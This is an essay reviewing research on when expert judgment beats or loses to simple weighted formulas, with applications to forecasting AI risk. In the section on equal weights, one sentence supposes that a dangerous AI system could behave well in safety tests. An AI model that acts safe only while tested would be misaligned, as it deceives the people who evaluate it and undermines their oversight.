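*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected the lens model statistics from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The averages were as follows.

| | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 259 | 200 | 27 |
| Judge's accuracy, *r*ₐ | .55 | .56 | .49 |
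| Match of weights, *G* | .81 | .83 | .68 |
| Predictability, *R*ₑ | .79 | .81 | .74 |
| Consistency, *R*ₛ | .80 | .79 | .83 |
| Unmodelled skill, *C* | .05 | .03 | .17 |
| Accuracy of the model of the judge, *G* · *R*ₑ | .64 | .67 | .51 |

Across all tasks, people gave the cues roughly the right weights, and the model of the judge was more accurate than the judge by about .09. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that removing a judge's inconsistency usually improves accuracy more than losing the judge's idiosyncratic knowledge reduces it.

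The average *C* of .05 is a poor guide to expert skill, though. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with two or three cues. In many of them, the experimenters had generated the outcomes as a weighted sum of the cues plus noise, which left no further pattern to find, so a low *C* among novices is expected. Karelaia and Hogarth also counted *C* as zero where an experimental paper gave no value for it.

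The experts' column is more relevant, and it is much more favourable to unstated skill. The experts had a *C* of .17, and their own models were more accurate by only about .01. Putting the experts' averages into the equation roughly explains why the gap was so small. Skill that a weighted sum of the recorded cues did not capture added about .06 to their accuracy, and inconsistency took away about .09.

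The experts were no more accurate than the novices, even after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the experts' tasks being less predictable. With the same adjustments, the experts did apply their weights more consistently. But because the 27 expert tasks were different from the novice tasks, these results don't show that experience teaches nothing.

The model of the judge outperforms the judge by the most when the outcome is predictable and the judge is inconsistent. Its advantage is also larger when the researcher supplies the cues, when the cues overlap little, and when the judges have little experience and no chance to learn the task. People who forecast AI risk have to find and assess the cues themselves, which reduces the model's advantage, although their inability to learn from past catastrophes of the kind they fear increases it.

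*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks resembling real decisions and excludes studies in which judges received feedback during the task. It includes 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices. Models of the judges outperformed the judges by .07 on average, and did so in 42 of the 52 tasks. The difference was .12 for novices and .03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts was −.07 to .10, so this evidence does not establish that models of experts do better than the experts.

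Students who estimated how long runners would take to finish a marathon did worse than their own models by .16 to .24. For forecasts of temperature and rainfall, the difference was zero. Judges beat their models most clearly in a 1963 study by L. C. Grebstein, where clinicians estimated patients' IQ from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test and were more accurate than their models by about .15. Five students doing the same task beat their models by .19, so seeing what the weighted sum missed did not require clinical experience.

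When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error, the estimated lead rose to .23, and replacing experts with a model then appeared to improve accuracy more than replacing novices did. They caution that this estimate uses fewer tasks and is not directly comparable with the .07. The .07 is safer to rely on because it describes predictions that people and formulas actually made.

### Equal weights and random weights

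A model of the judge predicts well even though nobody fitted its weights to outcomes. Dawes (1979) generalized this finding in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He called a weighted sum *proper* if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and *improper* if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition, a judge's past decisions or a choice to weigh every cue equally. Improper models often predict better than experts, and equal weights are about as good as any. In Goldberg's data, for example, an unweighted formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others correlated .44 with the diagnoses, while the best possible weights for all 11 scores reached .46.

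The lens model helps to explain why. A formula with equal weights is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ, and it can be less accurate than the best formula only because its *G* is lower. Suppose two cues have a correlation of .5 with each other, and the best formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. On standardised scores, the best formula has a variance of 7, the equal-weight formula has a variance of 3, and their covariance is 4.5, so their correlation, *G*, is 4.5/√21, or .98. If the best formula correlates .45 with the outcome, the equal-weight formula correlates .44. Even if the cues were uncorrelated, *G* would be .95.

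This works because cues that point the same way are partly interchangeable. A case that scores high on one tends to score high on the other, so shifting weight between them hardly changes the order of the cases. The direction of each cue matters far more than its exact weight. If the formula in the example subtracted the second cue instead of adding it, *G* would fall from .98 to .19.

Equal weights also avoid the overfitting that makes fitted weights less accurate on new cases. In a small sample, that loss of accuracy can easily exceed the slight advantage that the best weights have in theory.

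Equal weights can be used where there is no record of outcomes, and Dawes discusses their use in choosing a bullet for the Denver police. But someone still has to know which cues matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. People often disagree about this in the dispute over AI risk, and no choice of weights can settle the disagreement. For example, some find an AI system's good behaviour in safety tests reassuring, while others suspect that a dangerous system would behave well in tests too.

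Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had also tried weights picked at random, as long as each had the right sign. In five prediction tasks, these weights did as well as human judges or better on average. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) extended this work to three sets of hiring records from a consulting firm, covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, tests and group exercises, rated each one on seven qualities such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating in their heads. The criterion was the supervisor's later rating of the person's work.

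Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, applied them to every candidate and measured how well the resulting scores predicted job performance. They did this 10,000 times for each set of records. In another version, they drew new random weights for each candidate to imitate a judge with no consistency. The figures below are correlations with job performance, and those for random weights are averages over the 10,000 draws.

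| Method | Company A (231 people) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Random weights, the same for every candidate | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Weights fitted to job performance | .25 | .40 | .30 |

At Company B, every one of the 10,000 sets of consistent random weights predicted better than the psychologists in both periods. The psychologists did about as well as someone who changed the weights at random from one candidate to the next. At Company A, the consistent random weights predicted better than the psychologists in only 77% of the draws and by .01 on average, so the two were nearly equal.

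Poor weights alone would hardly explain the results at Company B. Even the worst set of consistent random weights scored .20 in the earlier period and .15 in the later one, compared with the psychologists' .16 and .13. To do as badly, a psychologist who weighed the qualities consistently would have had to rely almost entirely on one weak quality, or count a good rating against the candidate. Yu and Kuncel conclude that the main problem was inconsistency. But the inconsistency may have been between psychologists. Each set of records pools the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, and Yu and Kuncel had too few cases per psychologist to score them separately. If each psychologist had been perfectly consistent but had used different weights and standards from the others, the pooled ratings would also have looked erratic.

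The comparison may also have understated the psychologists' accuracy. Supervisors can rate only people who got the job. If the companies hired largely on the overall rating, few candidates with low ratings would be in the records, which would lower the correlation for the overall rating more than for the other scores. This could explain some of the gap between .16 and .34, but probably not all of it.

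The bottom row of the table also needs correcting, because Yu and Kuncel fitted those weights to the same people they tested them on. The standard adjustment for seven cues reduces .25, .40 and .30 to roughly .18, .36 and .27, which removes the advantage of the best weights over equal weights at Company A. The fitted weights would probably do a little worse still on new candidates.

Psychologists made the seven ratings themselves. A formula that combined these ratings, even with arbitrary weights, predicted performance at Company B about twice as well as the psychologists' own overall judgments. This agrees with Meehl's early evidence that trained observers are useful for what they notice, and it shows that accuracy was lost when they combined their observations into a verdict.

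### Skill that a low *C* can hide

A weighted sum can approximate a judgment reached in a quite different way, so a low *C* does not show that experts who talk of patterns are only adding up cues, and doing it badly.

In a hypothetical example, an outcome depends on whether two warning signs occur together, plus noise. The signs are independent, and each is present in half of all cases. A weighted sum of the two signs still correlates .82 with the presence of both, because cases with both signs always get the highest score. The outcome correlates only .4 with the combination because of the noise. An expert responds only to the combination, but inconsistently, so the expert's predictions correlate .6 with it. The expert's accuracy is .4 × .6 = .24. In the lens model, .16 of this comes from the weighted sum and only .08 from unmodelled skill, and *C* is about .10. The model of the judge has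 an accuracy of .33, well above the expert's.

Everything this expert knows is a pattern, yet *C* is about as low as it was for Goldberg's clinicians, so a low *C* does not show that a judge reasons by adding up signs. It would be better evidence that a judge lacks skill at reading patterns in which a sign is alarming in one context and reassuring in another. A weighted sum cannot reproduce such a reversal, so that skill would show up almost entirely in *C*.

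In an experiment that Goldberg describes, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson taught people a rule in which an object's value depended on the combination of its size, shape and colour. By the end of the training, one participant had learned the pattern, and his judgments correlated .84 with the true values. A weighted sum fitted to his judgments was more accurate, with a correlation of .89, even though the experimenters had designed the rule so that no weighted sum could express it.

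Yoav Ganzach later identified some of the clinicians' unmodelled skill in Goldberg's data. Goldberg had already tested 65 rules that clinicians commonly used for reading scores in combination. Only one was related to the diagnoses beyond what a weighted sum explained, and chance could account for that one. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, started from the clinicians' ratings instead of their professed rules, and found that the clinicians responded to how widely a patient's scores were scattered. When two patients had the same average on the scales associated with psychosis, the clinicians tended to rate a patient with one very high score and one low score as more psychotic than a patient with two middling scores. They were right to do so, because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. The clinicians who relied more on this scatter also tended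 to have a higher *C*.

This is one of the best examples of unstated skill in the literature on rules and experts. The clinicians' stated rules were nearly worthless, but their judgments reflected a valid one. Nobody seems to have asked whether they could have put it into words. Ganzach added this rule to the best formula, so anyone with the formula could use it without the clinicians. The improvement was modest. The formula's correlation with the diagnoses rose from .44 to .46 when he built it on one set of patients and tested it on another, and from .41 to .45 when he swapped the two sets.

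*C* can also be low because the researchers removed information the expert would have used. Most studies give the judge a paper profile with a few numbers. If reducing a patient to numbers has removed the pattern, the judge cannot respond to it, and *C* will be near zero. Nor can these studies measure what the expert would have noticed in person, including rare, decisive facts that no rule contains. Random errors in recording the outcome also lower *C*.

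In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, *C* averaged .13 when judges had to find the cues themselves and .03 when researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the formulas. A high *C* is therefore ambiguous, because it may come from reading the recorded cues as a pattern or from seeing something that nobody recorded.

An expert who claims to see patterns may therefore be right, and in the tasks given to experts, something of the kind did add to their accuracy, though by less than inconsistency reduced it. In a tested field, it is reasonable to accept that the insight may exist and to try to write it down, as Ganzach did. Meanwhile, it is reasonable to prefer consistently applying the expert's own weights, or averaging several experts, to relying on one expert's unaided judgment.

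For AI risk, *C*, *G* and *R*ₑ are all unknown because measuring them requires outcomes, so *C* may not be low. *R*ₛ can be measured without outcomes. A researcher could describe several dozen possible AI developments, ask alarmed and unalarmed experts to rate the danger of each, and repeat some of them a few weeks later without telling the experts. If an expert's ratings changed a great deal between the two occasions, that would be a reason to discount the expert's certainty, whether the expert was alarmed or not. Stable ratings would be much weaker evidence for trusting it. Among Goldberg's clinicians, those whose judgments followed a weighted sum most closely were no more accurate than the others.

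## Facts only the expert notices

Lens model studies suggest that experts gain only a little accuracy from combining recorded cues in ways a weighted sum cannot. The case for unstated skill is stronger where an expert notices something nobody has recorded. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes wrote that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. His example was chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to examine.

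### Nurses ahead of the blood test

The best-known example comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When the researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked how they did it, the nurses at first could not say. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein retell the story in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which they wrote to find out where they disagreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition seemed to work, such as fire commanders.

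Crandall and Getchell-Reiter then asked the nurses about particular babies and used their answers to identify a range of cues and patterns, some of which were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical knowledge could have misled a newcomer. Crandall and another researcher, Gamblian, later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and designed a course to teach new nurses the early signs. The course spread widely through the profession.

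The interviewing method is called *cognitive task analysis*. Interviewers assume that people cannot accurately explain why they made a decision, so they ask about one incident in detail and infer the cues from the answers. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows how the questioning works. Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system.

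Each interview lasted up to two hours. Militello asked the nurse to recall a baby in whom she had suspected the disease and been right. They drew a timeline of the case, and Militello asked what the nurse had thought and suspected at each point. The nurse then described a case in which her hunch had been wrong, and another in which she had missed the disease or mistaken it for something else.

Nursing textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses had a better scheme. They judged each sign against the history of that baby, and they knew what should come next if the disease was really developing. Militello turned their accounts into a short guide:

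- One or two early digestive signs, such as a growing waistline or hidden blood in the stool, are a reason to watch for more.
- Two or more of them together with signs of infection, such as a change in color or activity, are a reason to call a doctor, who may stop the baby's feeds.
- A hard or discolored abdomen needs attention at once.

A new nurse could follow this guide, and Militello suggested that electronic charts could highlight some of the signs automatically. But her list of infection signs also includes "look of the baby", which the interviews did not break down further. A nurse still has to notice that herself, though she can record whether she did.

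These interviews are better evidence of what the nurses paid attention to than of how often they were right. Militello chose her experts on their managers' recommendation and relied on their memories of old cases. She also worked for Klein's company, which had an interest in the method. She did not count how many babies the nurses had worried about needlessly, and Kahneman and Klein give no such count for the infection study either. To her surprise, she found few differences between the 14 very experienced nurses and the 5 with one to three years on the ward. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the signs. One strength of the infection study is that a laboratory result, rather than a colleague's opinion, showed that the nurses had been right.

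The nurses could explain much of their judgment once somebody asked about a particular baby, so an expert's "I can't tell you how I know" may only mean that nobody has asked in the right way. But the method needs past incidents with known outcomes, which a forecaster of an unprecedented event can't supply.

### Experts as measuring instruments

If experts are good at noticing facts but poor at combining them, they could do the noticing and leave the combining to a formula. Hillel Einhorn tested this in 1972, in the study of Hodgkin's disease that Kaufmann and colleagues used to explain the lens model. The pathologists rated each slide for overall severity and on nine features they considered relevant. All 193 patients eventually died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived.

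The pathologists' overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. When Einhorn put their nine separate ratings into a formula, its predictions were modestly but significantly related to how long patients lived. The pathologists had therefore recorded useful information but lost it when they made their overall ratings, even though those ratings could take into account anything on the slide, including features outside the nine.

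The comparison gave the formula an advantage, because Einhorn had fitted its weights to the survival times of earlier patients, while the pathologists may never have learned what became of theirs. The pathologists were also rating severity, which is not quite the same as predicting months of life. Einhorn's result shows that their ratings contained useful information, but not that a formula would have extracted it without outcome data.

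Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, addressed that gap. They built on a neglected part of Meehl's book to argue that clinicians supply information that tables of past frequencies cannot capture or outperform. In one of their two studies, models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistically fitted regression models. In the other, mechanically combining people's smaller judgments gave more accurate predictions than the people's own overall predictions. Dana and Thomas think the dispute has lasted because clinicians hear that statistics can replace their expertise. They argue that statistics cannot replace it, but that clinicians should still leave the final decision to a rule.

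Expert ratings are not always useful, however. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, an interviewer met each prisoner who was up for parole and rated the risk of future crime, among other things. John Carroll and colleagues followed the released men for a year and found that none of the interviewers' ratings correlated more than .06 with any of the outcomes (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*). A formula based on the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached .22, which is weak but better. Among parolees convicted of new offenses, though, the interviewers' rating of how prone a man was to assault correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime. A yes or no on past heroin use correlated .45.

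Because the interviewers had written down their ratings, researchers could find out which were useful. Dawes and colleagues would do the same with any impression an expert thinks important, including how much an interviewer likes a candidate. They admit that observing is hard to separate from combining. A nurse's sense that a baby looks wrong could be a single observation or a conclusion she has drawn from several signs. Either can go into a formula as one cue among others, so the distinction hardly matters here.

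### Professor Glotz's broken leg

Some facts are too rare for any formula to include. In Meehl's example, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday. If he has a broken leg this Friday, the table still gives 90%, but anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero. A *broken-leg case* is one in which a person can notice a rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out.

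Meehl accepted that clinicians could spot such facts, and might do so in ways that the statistical techniques of his day could not, but he thought they should still be scored. Once a clinician has made a definite guess, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially." Whenever the expert says a case is different, someone records that claim and the rule's prediction before the outcome is known. After enough cases, they count how often the rule was wrong when the expert said it would be.

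Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that scoring predictions by their average accuracy almost guarantees that statistical rules will beat clinicians. Suppose that a hundred people have identical records and 90 of them go to the movies. Anyone who knows only the record does best by predicting that all of them will go, which is right 90 times. A statistical rule does this, so a clinician with the same record can at best match it.

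His argument is sound for people who see only the record. But someone who also sees that the ten others have broken legs can be right a hundred times, which raises their average. Meehl's count is therefore a fair test of the claim to notice more, and doctors have sometimes passed it. In one 1989 study, a critical care specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. Dawes and colleagues point out that the specialist may have noticed valid signs at the bedside that the score left out, and that a formula including them might have done as well or better. A later version, APACHE-III, did outperform doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave the hospital. But the doctor at the bedside has better information until someone builds the improved formula.

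An expert can be good at spotting a rule's mistakes and still make the predictions worse. Suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a clinician overrules it in 15. If the rule was wrong in a share *q* of those 15, the clinician corrects 15*q* mistakes and introduces 15(1 − *q*) new ones. At *q* = 0.2 the clinician does no better than picking cases at random, and accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. At *q* = 0.4 the clinician finds the rule's mistakes at twice the rate of chance, but accuracy still falls to 77%. Overruling helps only when *q* is above one half. The same clinician might do better by overruling only the five clearest cases. If they were right about three, accuracy would rise to 81%.

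The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Overruling a reassuring forecast is worthwhile if *q* times the harm of a missed danger exceeds (1 − *q*) times the harm of a false alarm. If missing an infection is 20 times as bad as examining a healthy baby, a nurse should call the doctor whenever the chance of infection is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. She would be right to raise these alarms even if most of them were false. The difference in harm is a good reason to act on a warning from someone who is often wrong, but it does not make the warning more likely to be true.

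### Counting the exceptions

Dawes, Faust and Meehl had already reviewed this question in a 1989 article in *Science*. They concluded that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions,'" as quoted on the website CogSci Summaries. Much of the support for this came from experiments in which people saw a rule's answer and could change it. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their personality test scores, and the experts' judgments were less valid than the rule's.

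Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen tried the same thing with baseball. They showed people pairs of candidates for the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961 and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have given 14 correct answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer. The experts did worse than the non-experts, even though some of them may have remembered who had won, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have tried this in only a few settings.

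Dawes also tested exceptions to an admissions cutoff in his own department at the University of Oregon. He had found that the cutoff, based on grades and test scores, would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the admissions committee rejected and none whom it accepted. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, then secretly passed on any below it who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got ratings high enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes's explanation was that, for each of them, someone above the cutoff had a comparable strength. The trial shows that these applicants did not look exceptional to the committee, but not how they would have done as students, since none were admitted.

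Field studies have since followed people who overrule actuarial rules at work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers hire against its recommendation. When applicant pools were similar, managers who did this more often hired workers who left sooner. If the managers had mostly acted on good private information, the workers they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer.

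Bail decisions are harder to score, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this by using differences between judges who handled similar cases. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to conspicuous events, though the paper calls that evidence suggestive.

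The successful judges are the best evidence that overriding a rule is not always a mistake. They were a small minority, though, and an observer could not have identified them by their confidence. Finding them took a large set of scored decisions.

A study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was more encouraging. The workers decide which hotline calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a computer shows them a risk score for each call. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Presumably the call and the family's records gave them reasons to doubt it. Catching a faulty program's errors is easier than improving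 on a program that works, so this is good evidence for keeping a person involved but only weak evidence that the person predicts better than a working program.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more gains.

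People working with an AI generally did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when they were less accurate. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%, because they overruled it too often or in the wrong places. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. One plausible reason for the pattern is that people who know a task well can also tell when the AI has gone wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved enormously since then, so if the pattern still holds, there are now fewer tasks in which a person's corrections help.

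In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to read X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not consistently improve them, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own view and treated the two as more independent than they were. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist using the AI.

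### Using what the expert sees

When an expert says that a case is different, a listener can start by asking what the expert observed. Militello's questions are a good model because they cover particular events, including the expert's false alarms and misses. If the answer is something as plain as a broken leg, the listener can check it instead of relying on the expert's authority. If it is a sign the listener can't see, such as the look of a baby, the expert can still record it the same way each time.

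The observation can then become one input to the forecast. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding it to the formula, where its value can be measured. A cruder method is to average the expert's forecast with the rule's. In a 1990 study of business forecasting, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager," partly because the managers had information that the models lacked. A fixed average uses what the manager knows without letting the manager decide when to ignore the model, and such decisions caused most of the lost accuracy in the override studies.

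For the exceptions that remain, the listener has to record how often the expert is right, and a useful record takes many cases. Even being right about 14 of 20 claimed exceptions could be luck, since someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 6% of the time. If ten experts were only guessing, there would be a nearly even chance that at least one of them did that well. People who overrule rules in hiring, bail and child welfare make enough decisions to build a long record. Someone who claims a single exception, about an event that can happen only once, can't build one, so anyone who accepts the claim has to rely on the stated observation.

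## When practice makes intuition reliable

Most people who ask others to trust their judgment cannot show a long record of scored predictions, but a listener can still ask how they learned to judge. Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years on when professional intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, since Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts exposed and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed, but they ended up agreeing.

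### Intuition as recognition

Part of their account comes from chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, learned over about ten years of serious play. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how Chase and Simon showed players a board for a few seconds and asked them to recall the position. Masters did much better than novices on positions from real games but lost their advantage when the pieces were placed at random, because their good memory was specific to chess.

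Klein found something similar among fire commanders. In 1986 he and two colleagues studied how commanders choose a plan when there is no time to compare many. The commanders usually considered only one option, not the two that the researchers had expected. A commander recognized the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan or turned to the next most plausible one. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*.

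Kahneman and Klein accept Simon's definition of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill but cannot say how she knows is doing the same kind of thing as a child who recognizes a dog but cannot list the features of dogs.

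Someone can have a reliable intuition without being able to explain it, but only if the situation contains patterns to recognize and they have had the chance to learn them. If either condition is missing, the intuition can be right only by luck.

### A valid environment and the chance to learn it

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The person must work in a *valid environment*, where observable cues are stably related to outcomes, and must have had long practice there with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses, so an experienced commander's feeling about the floor deserves a lot of trust. A trader's feeling about a share deserves much less, because any public information that predicted the price would already have moved it.

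A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bets win more often over time, and players can learn to spot them.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens *wicked*. His best example is a physician of the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease and made his hunches come true. A hiring manager has a milder version of the same problem, since she sees how the people she hired perform but not how the people she rejected would have performed.

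People don't have to learn everything from their own mistakes. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody has to find out personally which mushrooms are poisonous, and that medical students start from the results of thousands of studies. But the students still have to practice on patients, with someone to correct them. A field's collective knowledge can make up for a shortage of personal experience only if somebody has observed the outcomes.

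The two conditions also help explain why rules so often beat experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, the tasks in Grove's tally were generally noisy or very complex, with weak cues that people find hard to detect and harder to apply consistently. People with enough practice usually find a simple, strong cue if one exists. Rules also beat people at highly predictable tasks, but only because people's attention lapses. Intuition should have its clearest advantage where the environment is regular but nobody has written the cues down, as with the neonatal nurses.

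### Why confidence misleads

In 1955 Kahneman was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt strongly that he knew each one and could predict how he would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He named this unjustified confidence the *illusion of validity*.

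The illusion persists because people's confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality. If a candidate speaks firmly, stands straight and takes charge of his group, an interviewer may see three separate signs of a good officer, though all three may come from one trait that has little to do with command. Kahneman and Klein note that people tend to be overconfident when their evidence is weak and redundant.

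A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. When people are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, they immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities get it wrong, though a few seconds of checking would reveal the mistake.

Some people learn to match their confidence to their accuracy. When American weather forecasters said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time, whereas people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. The forecasters make a prediction every day and find out by the next day whether it came true. So a stated level of confidence is informative when the speaker has seen their confidence scored many times on the same kind of question.

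Kahneman later found evidence in favor of intuition, as he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He designed a new interview for army recruits in which the interviewer asked factual questions about six traits and scored each before moving to the next. The interviewers complained of being turned into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the closed-eyes score did just as well as the sum. The interviewers' intuition became useful once they had collected the right facts.

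### Skilled at one task and not at the next

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether researchers had found real skill in them. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists.

| Evidence of skill | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
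| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Some of each | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The successful professions mostly deal with things that stay the same or behave regularly, and their members repeat similar tasks and learn how well they did. The unsuccessful ones mostly predict what people will do. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used this pattern to explain why decision researchers and cognitive psychologists had reached opposite conclusions about experts. The decision researchers had mainly studied fields like clinical psychology, and the cognitive psychologists fields like physics.

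The two groups also measure skill differently, which may account for some of the pattern. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with the best people in their field, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best available formula, which is a much harder test. An experienced clinician could look skilled by the first standard and poor by the second.

A profession is also too broad a unit for judging expertise. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well and miss signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) likewise argues that researchers should assess competence one task at a time.

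An expert's intuition can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another that sounds almost the same. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can learn to say what a company's shares should be worth, given its earnings and the market, because the cues are known and analysts largely agree. Predicting whether the price will rise from there is close to impossible, yet the analyst uses the same knowledge for both questions and probably feels equally competent. Kahneman thought a major source of this illusion of validity was that professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and carry the confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late and ambiguous.

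Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. He found that engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to give opinions outside their specialty, perhaps because they bear the consequences of their errors directly.

### Tetlock's political forecasters

Kahneman and Klein chose long-term political forecasting as their example of an environment with almost no valid cues. Their evidence was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, in which 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions over almost 20 years.

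Collins describes Tetlock's method in an online summary, *Expert Political judgment*. Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, which reviewers also used to compare doctors with models. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience.

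The experts barely beat someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they were no more accurate if they had more experience or were forecasting in their own specialty. Rules that extended the recent past into the future beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by far more, as Collins reports in a separate review of the book.

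One difference among the experts that did matter was their style of thinking. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, and others foxes, who drew on many small ideas and were more willing to admit mistakes. When events surprised them, the foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that their own earlier statements required, and the hedgehogs by about 19%. The foxes forecast better, but they only barely beat the rule "always predict no change", according to a passage from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* reproduced in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*.

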